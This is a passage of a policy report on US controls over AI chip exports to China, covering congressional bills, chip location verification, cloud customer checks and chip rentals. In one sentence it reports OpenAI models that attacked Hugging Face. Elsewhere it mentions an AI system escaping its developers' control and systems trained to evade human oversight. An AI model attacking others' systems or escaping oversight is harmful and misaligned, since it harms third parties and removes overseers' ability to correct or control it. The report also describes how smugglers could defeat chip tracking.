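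Too few chips were delivered to show whether H200 sales would have strengthened China's army or, as Sacks hoped, kept Chinese companies dependent on American chips. The approvals better show how much risk the administration was willing to take. If all 880,000 chips had been H200s, they would have added about 880,000 H100-equivalents to a Chinese total of roughly 2 million. China's computing power would have grown by over 40%, which is hard to describe as a minor exception to the controls.

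### Discretion over a single company's sales

Case-by-case review is less predictable for a Chinese buyer than a presumption of denial, because officials can approve one application and refuse another very similar one. The January rule lists what an applicant must supply, but it does not require BIS to approve an application that meets every condition. BIS can also disqualify a testing laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters using that laboratory then lose the easier case-by-case review until they find another laboratory.

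Licensing gives the president more power than a fixed threshold would. BIS works for him, and he can change its policy without asking Congress or the public. He can also use approvals in negotiations with Beijing. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Trump in July of turning export controls into a "bargaining chip". Meeks pointed out that the Commerce Department had not added a Chinese company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters had reported a month earlier that the department was holding back more than 100 additions to avoid raising tensions.

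Nvidia's influence comes partly from its size, since a policy on advanced chips for China is largely a policy on Nvidia's chips. The company also supplies much of the information BIS relies on, including how many chips it has sold in the United States and whether American orders will suffer. Huang could also make his case to the president in person, an opportunity with no equivalent for smaller chipmakers or critics of the sales. The 15% deal followed one of their meetings, and the H200 decision followed months of his lobbying.

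If the government receives a quarter of the proceeds from a chip sale, it has a financial reason to approve a sale that it is supposed to judge on security grounds. The sums are small next to the federal budget, so this may not change many decisions, but the payments make it harder to trust that security comes first.

The administration replied that rigid controls become outdated. Kessler said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controls "should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security", and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology. Sacks argued that the president needs to be free to position the United States against China.

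This reply is partly right. A president can tighten controls quickly, as Trump did with the H20, and he can trade access to an older chip for something he values more. Washington's relaxed approach may have helped it reach the September agreement on AI talks. But the case for flexibility does not depend on secrecy. Commerce gave Congress its list of H200 applications in confidence, so until Mast released the records, outsiders could not judge what the administration was giving up or whether companies with better access got better treatment.

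### Megaspeed and the crisis at Nvidia

In November 2026 a scandal made lawmakers much less willing to leave these decisions to the administration. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, was suspected of helping China obtain restricted chips. According to the New York Times, Commerce agents had investigated it for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The Justice Department then took over the case. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

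In August 2025, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for export licences. In December, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. Critics argued that the government was trading national security controls for revenue.

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its rule on Chinese firms that rent chips abroad, and a week later it put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List. The scandal may only have sped up the rental rule, since Kessler had already promised further regulation of chips and AI in July. The scandal had a clearer effect on Congress. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported the day after Huang's resignation that House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a "developing consensus"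 for limiting chip exports to China. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, also supported adding restrictions to the annual defence bill.

### From the GAIN AI Act to the AI Overwatch Act

Congress had come close to restricting the sales a year earlier. The GAIN AI Act, championed by Republican senator Jim Banks, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American companies before sending them to China. It had support in both parties, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing, and negotiators removed it from the defence bill in December 2025. The promise about American orders in BIS's January rule is a weaker version of this requirement, because sellers certify their own compliance and a president can repeal it.

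The AI Overwatch Act, which Mast introduced in the House, goes further. His committee approved it in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Under the committee's version, chips above a performance threshold would need a licence, and Congress could block each licence by joint resolution. Chips above a second, higher threshold could not go to China or other countries of concern. Meeks, who would have preferred to ban the H200 outright, said this would stop Blackwell sales for at least two years.

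Mast compared the AI Overwatch Act to the way Congress reviews weapons sales. A president can veto a joint resolution to block a sale. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. The Act would give Congress information and a chance to object publicly, but Congress would usually need two-thirds of each house to stop a sale the president wanted.

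Sacks opposed the bill because it would constrain the president. Mast answered that it would build on Trump's own limits on the most advanced chips. Darrell Issa, the Republican who voted present, worried that it would make Congress a regulator, a role he said Congress was not good at. He suggested putting the congressional review at the start of the application process to avoid delaying production. His concern about delays seems sensible, since chipmakers have to reserve factory capacity long before delivery.

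In July, Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The House passed its own version that month by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). Negotiators then had to reconcile the two. The White House usually asks for changes at this stage, and it was at this stage that the GAIN AI Act was dropped in 2025.

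This time, congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs agreed in early December to include the chip bills: the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking exported chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said that the best chips should go to American companies. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against a bill intended to ensure this.

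### What the defence bill would change

The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. The United States would first negotiate with allies for tighter restrictions on what companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan may sell to China. If the talks failed, it would impose controls on those companies itself. An earlier text would have stopped them from servicing some machines that Chinese factories already own. The text was changed in negotiations, and they would now need American permission instead.

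This could slow China's chip production more than a ban on selling finished chips, because factories need constant maintenance. It would also give Washington more power over its allies' companies. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, and under the softened text an American official could decide whether the company may repair a machine it sold legally. The Dutch and Japanese governments might accept this as part of a common policy, but they would have less say in that policy if Washington could act without them.

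The AI Overwatch Act would change less about Blackwell chips in the short run, since Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get them. Its main effect would be to stop him or a later president from reversing that position. The two-tier version that Mast's committee approved would still allow H200 sales to be licensed, subject to review by Congress. The bill also covers renting chips abroad.

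Reports disagree about how long the Blackwell ban would last. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that the revised bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips, but Eastland reported three days later that the ban would last at least 18 months. Both could be right if the ban is permanent but officials may raise its performance threshold after 18 months. Congress had not released the final text by 4 December, so the length remains unsettled.

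Neither house had voted on the final defence bill by then, so the chip restrictions were not yet law. They will probably become law unless someone removes them at the last moment, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If the ban lasts only 18 months and starts when the president signs the bill, it could expire in mid-2028. Blackwell will be an old chip by then, but Anthropic expects AI to become transformative at about that time.

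## Tracking chips after they are sold

The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills that congressional leaders agreed to include in the December 2026 defence bill, concerns chips that have already left the United States. An export licence names a buyer and a destination, but the buyer can later resell a server or ship it to another country. The Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check for this. Several methods exist, though none is hard to defeat on its own. Foreign buyers also worry that a government able to locate their chips will next want to switch them off.

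### How officials lose sight of a chip

Some customers buy AI chips directly from Nvidia, but many buy from server makers, distributors or small resellers around the world. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia is not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless it knows that the reseller means to divert them. Ignoring obvious warning signs is no defence. A reseller that sends a controlled chip to China breaks American law, but BIS can't act until it finds out, and it can't easily inspect a foreign company's records.

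If smugglers have supplied about a third of China's AI computing power, better tracking could tighten the controls without changing which chips need a licence. It could also help honest buyers. The original bill, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), suggested that tracking might allow "increased flexibility in export controls", so a Malaysian company that could prove where its chips were might find it easier to buy more.

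### Timing a signal

GPS is a poor way to locate AI chips. Its signals often can't get through data centre walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment.

Most researchers prefer to time a signal. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message over the internet. The chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, which shows which chip is answering. The time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be, because light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond:

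maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip is not in mainland China, which is over 2,000 km away. Ruling out mainland China from a landmark in Seoul would require a faster reply, because a signal could travel to the Chinese city of Qingdao, about 600 km away, and back in 6 milliseconds.

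The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near the landmark. A slow reply is very little evidence of where the chip is. The method is therefore better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at finding one that has disappeared.

Internet traffic also takes detours. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km instead of the direct 7,500. Someone faking a chip's location might also use radio, which is faster than fibre, at about 300 km per millisecond. Using that speed in the formula would stop radio from helping them, but the paper's rough experiments suggest that chips that really are near a landmark, as their owners claim, might then fail the check more than half the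 time.

Officials could allow more time for replies, but this also helps smugglers. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, point out that any slack lets an attacker relay the messages from a forbidden region. If the Singapore landmark accepted replies that took up to 25 milliseconds, the limit would be 2,500 km, and a chip in southern China with a fast private line might pass.

A smuggler could also extract the chip's secret key and put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would then answer the location check on time. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by their physical quirks instead of a stored key. The method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

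Timing can locate a chip if its owner cooperates, but an owner who doesn't want to cooperate can cut the power. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports locating one Nvidia chip to within 44 km and another to within 270 km, with better results where landmarks were closer.

### Software, inspectors and parcels

Inventory software runs on the owner's servers and reports which chips they contain. It is cheap to use on thousands of chips, but it reports nothing about servers where the owner has not installed it.

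Inspectors can check on chips in person, which Avellar and Grunewald consider one of the most effective methods but too expensive to use routinely. Inspectors can also be fooled. American prosecutors allege that the men charged in the Supermicro smuggling case put manufacturer's labels and serial numbers on dummy servers to replace machines already sent to China, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors therefore need to test that the machines work as well as check their labels.

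BIS could instead pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to an American embassy. If a company has secretly sent a tenth of its chips to China, a random request for 30 has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one of them. Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would cause little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. But BIS would need a register of who owns which chip, and embassy staff who could recognise a replica.

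| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Timed signal | The chip's key is within a certain distance of a landmark | Chips in transit, in storage or switched off; stolen keys |
| Inventory software | Which chips are on the enrolled servers | Servers the owner leaves out |
| On-site inspection | Working chips are there that day | What happens after the inspectors leave |
| Random return request | The chosen chips are probably still in the country | Good replicas; the rest of the chips, if the sample is small |

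None of these methods shows who is using a chip over the internet. They are more useful together, for example if a failed timing test prompts an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald claim only that the methods would make smuggling more expensive, not that they would stop every smuggler.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025. It covered the AI chips on the Commerce Control List and computers containing them. It apparently would not have covered the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay below the list's thresholds. It would have covered chips already abroad only if someone moved them to another country or transferred them within the same one.

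The Chip Security Act bill originally gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification, but let the Secretary choose the technique. In July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* extended the deadline to a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The table draws on the 2025 text and on Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), a critical reading of the Foreign Affairs Committee's version by a blogger with no legal training.

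| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required mechanism | Location verification | Any of several mechanisms, including timed signals and periodic audits |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Reporting of diversion or tampering | Required within 180 days | Final rule due within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| If the study finds some appropriate | Commerce must require them within two years | Commerce may require them within two years |

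If President Trump signed the March version in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027 and stronger ones might not arrive until late 2030. Rehman expects dangerous AI sooner than that and thinks these deadlines are far too long. She also objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, which gives a smuggler time to borrow the missing chips back. Commerce could fix the audit problem in its regulations, since periodic audits can also be unannounced.

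The more important change is allowing a choice of mechanisms. Nvidia would have to add something to its chips or their software if the law required location verification, but might need only an audit if the law accepted those too. This answers much of the industry's objection about technology, but it lets the Commerce Department, which has also been approving chip sales to China, decide how strong the system will be.

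The Senate's defence bill contained the Act by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland reported that the agreed version, which had not yet been published, would require a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism".

### From finding chips to disabling them

A location check doesn't let anyone disable a chip. The landmark server sends a message, and the chip signs it and keeps working. A kill switch would let someone outside the data centre disable the chip. This would be a much greater power than export controls now give the US government, which can refuse a licence for a future sale but can't disable chips that a customer has already bought and installed.

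China's government treated location tracking and remote shutdown as parts of the same threat. In late July 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over possible back doors (hidden ways into a chip). It claimed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips contained location tracking and could be shut down remotely. American researchers had proposed such features, but that does not show that the H20 had them.

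In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement aimed at American lawmakers as well as Beijing, Nvidia denied that its chips contained any of the three. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He also cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes the Chip Security Act, notes that only one commercial phone ever included it.

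The Clipper comparison is a strong argument against a kill switch, because anyone who stole the means of disabling Nvidia's chips could also disable those in American hospitals and laboratories. It is a weaker argument against location checks, because someone who forges a chip's reply does not gain control of the chip. But any new code can contain mistakes, and the 2025 bill required officials to study whether security mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities.

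Buyers have reason to think that location tracking could lead to remote disabling. The 2025 bill directed the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include disabling them. The IAPS paper says that timing checks would not allow "invasive, unilateral monitoring", but it also suggests that regulators could later use "region locking", where a chip stops working if it cannot verify its location. The design by Rajaraman and colleagues combines a location check with a short-lived permission to run. A Malaysian hospital using such a chip would depend on whoever renewed the permission, and a network fault could cause the hospital to be mistaken for a smuggler.

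Remote disabling could be valuable if criminals were misusing stolen chips or an AI system had escaped its developers' control. But it would also let an American president threaten another country's economy during a trade dispute. Foreign customers can't dismiss that risk after Washington's order against Fable 5 in June 2026. Congress could reassure them by requiring location checks and forbidding remote disabling in the same law. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but buyers would have some warning.

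### Nvidia builds a tracker

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, called the mechanisms in the Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall. Researchers reply that they have already built a simple version for Nvidia's H100 and that it would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

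In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence. A small program that customers install on their servers sends data about each chip's health, use and configuration to a service Nvidia runs. Nvidia published the program's code so that customers can inspect it, and says the program can only read data, not change how a chip works. The service can also show where chips are, partly by measuring network delays. Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026.

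The software was optional at first, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, called this a weak defence against smuggling because a smuggler would not install it. In November 2026, with lawmakers angry about Megaspeed, Nvidia began requiring it of Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted to become official partners and get preferred access to its chips. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States, which will have to use the software to verify their chips' identity and location during BIS audits. Nvidia also promised physical inspections, but TechRadar, in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, found no details about penalties.

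The objection that tracking is infeasible looks much weaker now that Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, is requiring customers to use tracking software. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, so it works on a useful scale. But that is probably less than 1% of the world's AI chips, and most customers enrolled so far chose to take part. Nobody has shown that the software would detect a company's attempts to deceive it. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), cryptographic checks of a chip's identity work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100 or H200.

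Nvidia's position has changed more on consent than on kill switches. In 2025 it defended software that customers used voluntarily, but some customers must now accept the software to buy chips. If the final Act allows inventory monitoring, Commerce might accept Fleet Intelligence as sufficient. Nvidia would then both sell the chips and supply the evidence of where they went, so BIS would have good reason to use independent auditors as well.

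### Checking an international limit on training

If the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model, so that safety research had time to catch up, each would want proof that the other was complying. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export controls would be a useful trial for methods of checking compliance, and Rehman wants Commerce to record every exported chip's location and user partly for this purpose. The March 2026 text allows such a record but does not require it.

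A chip's location doesn't show whether a large data centre has spent two months training a frontier model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need to verify the work the chips were doing, which the 2025 bill only proposed to study. Timing is also too imprecise to show whether thousands of chips are in one building or spread across a region.

The register would have to include chips that never left their own country, such as Huawei's in China and most of Nvidia's in the United States. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make such advanced chips as of 2023, so inspectors could start by counting chips there. But China would hardly trust landmarks run by Nvidia or keys issued in Washington, and the Americans would be just as suspicious of a Chinese system. The two countries would need equipment that both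 could examine, and probably inspectors from other countries.

They would also have to look for undeclared data centres. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on checking known facilities in Iraq and failed to detect the country's secret nuclear weapons programme. A system that times signals only to registered chips could miss undeclared data centres in the same way.

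## The proposal to make cloud providers identify foreign customers

Officials can know where a chip is without knowing who is using it over the internet. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that train large AI models. The proposal began as a measure against hackers, and the government added AI later. Combining the two aims caused much of the trouble, because a hacker needs only one cheap server, while a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of chips.

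### From rented servers to AI training

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. According to Insurance Journal's *Trump Order Allows Government to Block Use of U.S. Cloud Services* (2021), observers saw it as a response to SolarWinds, a hacking campaign that used infected software to reach government agencies. The order itself described how foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them, and switch to others before investigators can get the records. It said that buying through foreign resellers makes the hackers even harder to trace. Trump's national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, called this a "longstanding, critical, security loophole" in *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien* (2021).

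Trump gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose a rule that would make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. It took three years.

By then some AI researchers wanted similar checks for a different reason. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed requiring companies that rent out computing power to know their customers, as banks must. The scheme would apply only above a compute threshold, which the government would adjust as the technology changed. Egan and Heim thought this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, because the government could limit how much computing power a customer gets and suspend access at any time. They also hoped officials could use the records to spot sudden advances early.

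President Biden adopted part of this idea in Executive Order 14110. He told the Commerce Department to require reports when foreigners train large models on American cloud services, and to make foreign resellers check their customers' identities too.

### What providers would have had to do

The result was *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on 29 January. It applied to any American person or company that offered infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. It also covered free trials, American resellers, and proxy services, which pass on a user's traffic and can hide where it comes from. A foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company did not count as a provider.

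Each provider would have needed a written customer identification programme. For every foreign customer, it had to record:

- name, address, email address and telephone number;
- means and source of payment;
- the internet addresses from which the customer used or managed the account, with dates and times.

It also needed these details for a company's beneficial owners, the individuals who own at least 25% of it or exercise substantial control over it. Trump's order had also called for national identification numbers, but BIS dropped them as too burdensome. Providers could check identities with documents or by other means, as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They had to keep the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. American customers were exempt, but providers first had to establish that they were American.

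A provider could sell through a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran a similar programme. If the provider learned that a reseller had broken the rules and not fixed the problem, it had to end the relationship within 30 days.

Providers could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if they had a good enough programme for detecting and stopping abuse. The exemption did not cover the reports on AI training.

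### One start-up's training run

Suppose a start-up in Nairobi wants to rent chips from an American cloud company. Its two founders own 40% each and an investor owns the other 20%. At sign-up, the start-up gives its own details and those of both founders, but it needs to give the investor's only if he has substantial control over the start-up. The cloud company checks the details and opens the account. If it cannot verify one of the founders, it might refuse to open the account, or allow restricted use while it tries again.

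For a year the start-up fine-tunes small open models, and nobody reports anything. Then it signs a contract to train a large model of its own. Whether the cloud company has to report this depends on technical conditions that BIS planned to publish later. If BIS had chosen 10^26 FLOP, a threshold Biden used in his order, reaching it would take a little over three months on 30,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed. At Jack Clark's 2024 prices, the run would cost at least $70 million, so few start-ups would ever reach the threshold.

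The cloud company has 15 days to file a report that identifies the start-up and gives the estimated number of operations, the expected start and finish dates, and the type of chip. The report also describes how the start-up protects its weights and lists any unauthorised access to them in the past four years. BIS can ask for more information, and the company has another 15 days to answer. If the start-up had rented through a reseller in Dubai, the reseller would have reported to the American company, which would have passed the report on within 30 days of the deal.

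Meanwhile the start-up can begin training without permission, and BIS cannot stop the run merely because it has received a report. The proposal let the Commerce Secretary forbid or restrict accounts for particular foreign customers or a whole country, but only on evidence of malicious cyber activity involving American cloud services. A ban could last a year, and the Secretary could extend it. The draft was inconsistent about when a ban would start. BIS mentioned 30 days in its explanation, but the text of the rule gave providers 180 days to act, which would give a hacker enough time to move.

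If a training run looked dangerous but had no connection with hacking, Commerce would have had to use its separate powers to review technology transactions.

### Government sight of private computing

Under the Stored Communications Act, the government generally needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to get customer records from companies that offer storage or processing to the public. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, argued that the training reports would make cloud companies break this law by handing over names, payment details and connection records without any of these. It asked Commerce to drop the reports or limit them to companies the Act doesn't cover.

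Supporters could reply that the reports would cover only a few very large customers and would not include their data or code. Those limits would reduce the intrusion but would not make it lawful. Without the reports, the government could still use subpoenas, as the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out, but it would first need to know which customers to ask about, and the reports were meant to identify them.

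It was also unclear whether there would be few reports. BIS's definition included models that could help with misinformation or with tricking people into giving up passwords, which describes almost any model that generates text or images. The technical conditions would presumably have narrowed the definition, but nobody could comment on them because BIS had not published them. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), written on behalf of mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, objected that BIS apparently meant to issue the conditions without public consultation.

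The i2Coalition also said that providers cannot see what customers run on their servers, so they cannot know who is training a model. This is a fair point about ordinary hosting, but it is less convincing about renting 30,000 chips for three months, which a customer could hardly do without discussing it with the provider. BIS could have avoided most of the problem by basing the duty on how much computing customers rent, which providers must know to bill them.

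The identity checks would have affected far more people than the training reports. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that stored personal records would attract hackers, and the i2Coalition worried about people under repressive governments who rely on private connections. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) raised concerns about collecting and disclosing users' information, and Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) warned that the checks threatened free speech. Logs of who connected from where would help someone trace a dissident just as much as they help an investigator trace a hacker.

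According to the i2Coalition, the Motion Picture Association had argued that the checks should also cover web hosts and companies that register website names, presumably because of film piracy.

### Costs and the largest providers

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would cost American companies between about $270,000 and $172 million a year. The range is wide partly because the bureau did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The i2Coalition thought even the upper figures were much too low.

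| | BIS's estimate | i2Coalition's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Companies affected | 25 to 1,837 | Over 17,000 in the census category it thought fitted best |
| Setting up a programme | $9,440 per company | Over $1 million for a smaller company, by one member's estimate |
| Checking one customer | $39 | $500 to $4,500, from a survey of banks |

The banks are probably a poor comparison, because they check corporate clients for money laundering and have to do so much more thoroughly. The setup cost matters more for competition, because a million dollars is a tenth of annual revenue for a hosting company that takes in $10 million but hardly noticeable to Amazon. BIS itself believed that four large providers dominated the market. Its proposal would have let small resellers adopt a bigger provider's programme, which would save them money but make them more dependent on that provider.

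BIS refused to exempt small companies because hackers could use them instead. This is a good reason to cover small companies in a rule about hacking, but it applies poorly to AI training because few small hosts own enough chips to train a frontier model. A separate rule on training would have burdened most of the i2Coalition's members very little.

Large cloud companies had the most to gain from the exemption for detecting abuse, because they already employ security teams to do it. CCIA (2024), a trade association that speaks for leading providers, emphasised its members' experience in securing cloud services. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) also saw potential in the exemption and drawbacks in identity checks. But it wanted BIS to specify the minimum a programme must contain, give providers time to build one, and follow a fair process before revoking an exemption. The i2Coalition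 feared that qualifying would take more work than checking identities. If so, small providers would have had to check identities anyway.

### Foreign clouds and false identities

Both the i2Coalition and the Center for Democracy & Technology expected some customers to leave for foreign providers, which might be less secure. Moving is easy for someone who rents one small server. The Nairobi start-up would have found it much harder to get 30,000 H100s elsewhere, because American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. That advantage will shrink as other countries build data centres, and a strict American rule would give the owners of those data centres a selling point.

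Customers who stayed could give false identities. In 2023 a committee that advises the president on telecommunications security concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers, according to the i2Coalition. It expected the trade in stolen identities to grow to meet the demand. The committee had seen no rigorous studies, so its conclusion was a judgment. It still seems right for cheap servers, because hackers who can break into a government agency can probably also get a stolen passport.

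A stolen passport is less useful for negotiating a $70 million contract, but a customer might be able to hide behind a shell company. If five partners each own 20% of the company, none of them reaches the 25% threshold. An owner might also hold shares on behalf of someone whose name appears nowhere. BIS would have counted anyone with substantial control as well, but it was still asking the public how to define that, and a cloud company has few ways to investigate who actually controls a customer.

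### What officials would learn from a training report

Officials would have learned little about how dangerous a model was, even from an honest report. The basic report would have covered who was training the model, how big the run was and how well the developer guarded the weights, but not what data the model was learning from or what the developer wanted it for. It also did not include safety tests, so officials would not have known how the model behaved.

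The customer's name might be the most useful information a cloud company reports for combating misuse. Intelligence agencies might recognise that a customer is a front for a foreign army, even if its documents had satisfied the company. But a criminal can use an existing model or fine-tune an open one, which takes far too little computing power to be reported under any sensible threshold.

The reports would have been even less useful against misalignment, because the size of a training run does not reveal the model's aims. The reporting duty also covered only foreign customers, so it would not have applied to the OpenAI models that later attacked Hugging Face. Biden's order had separate reporting rules for American developers.

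Still, officials could use a report to decide which foreign developers to question. This would help only if they had the time and knowledge to follow up, and BIS assumed in its cost estimate that two officials would review 500 notifications of all kinds.

### Why the proposal stalled

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), and Biden left office without issuing a final rule. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, he removed the instruction behind the training reports and the new duties for foreign resellers. The basic identity checks came from Trump's own 2021 order, so they did not depend on Biden's. But Trump had only told Commerce to propose a rule, with no deadline for finishing it. Commerce does not appear to have finalised the proposal or formally withdrawn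 it.

Politics probably explains part of the delay. The checks would have burdened American companies and inconvenienced their customers, including Americans who had to prove they were not foreign. Nobody had measured the benefit. Controls on Chinese access affect fewer customers, and both parties in Congress support them.

Export controls also give BIS more leverage, because a buyer who needs a licence for a chip has to accept the licence's conditions. BIS does not need a new system covering every cloud account. In 2026 it wrote customer checks into its H200 licences and issued a separate rule on Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Neither measure does much about a hacker from some other country who rents a cheap American server, which was the problem Trump's order was meant to solve.

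## Controls on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers would not have stopped this, because it would mainly have required American providers to keep records and file reports. On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule that restricts such rentals directly. The rule took effect on 19 November (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), but lawyers doubt that BIS had the power to issue all of it.

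### How renting stayed legal

American export law regulates the movement of goods, software and technology. A company in Shenzhen can train a model on chips that never leave Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had therefore advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as WilmerHale quotes it. Cloud companies had relied on this understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

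In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. The rule did not expressly mention rentals. The National Law Review explains that companies took this to mean data centres abroad could buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, though smugglers probably sent some of those chips on to China.

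Nobody knows exactly how much computing power Chinese companies rented this way. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. That capacity includes ordinary computing as well as AI chips, and Malaysia did not require data centres to disclose their users.

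### The Remote Access Security Act

Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed to close the gap with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. BIS could then require licences and penalise violations. It would have to inform two congressional committees of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

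Members of both parties told the House that existing law left a gap. According to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Lawler said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access". Bill Huizenga, another Republican, argued for the bill by saying "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Michael Baumgartner, a co-sponsor, worried about surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. He also worried about people training "systems that evade human oversight", though misalignment rarely came up in debates about chip exports.

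The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where a 2024 version had also stalled. Senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill, but the Senate has not passed either one. Eastland lists three chip bills for the December defence bill, and the Act is not among them.

### What the November rule requires

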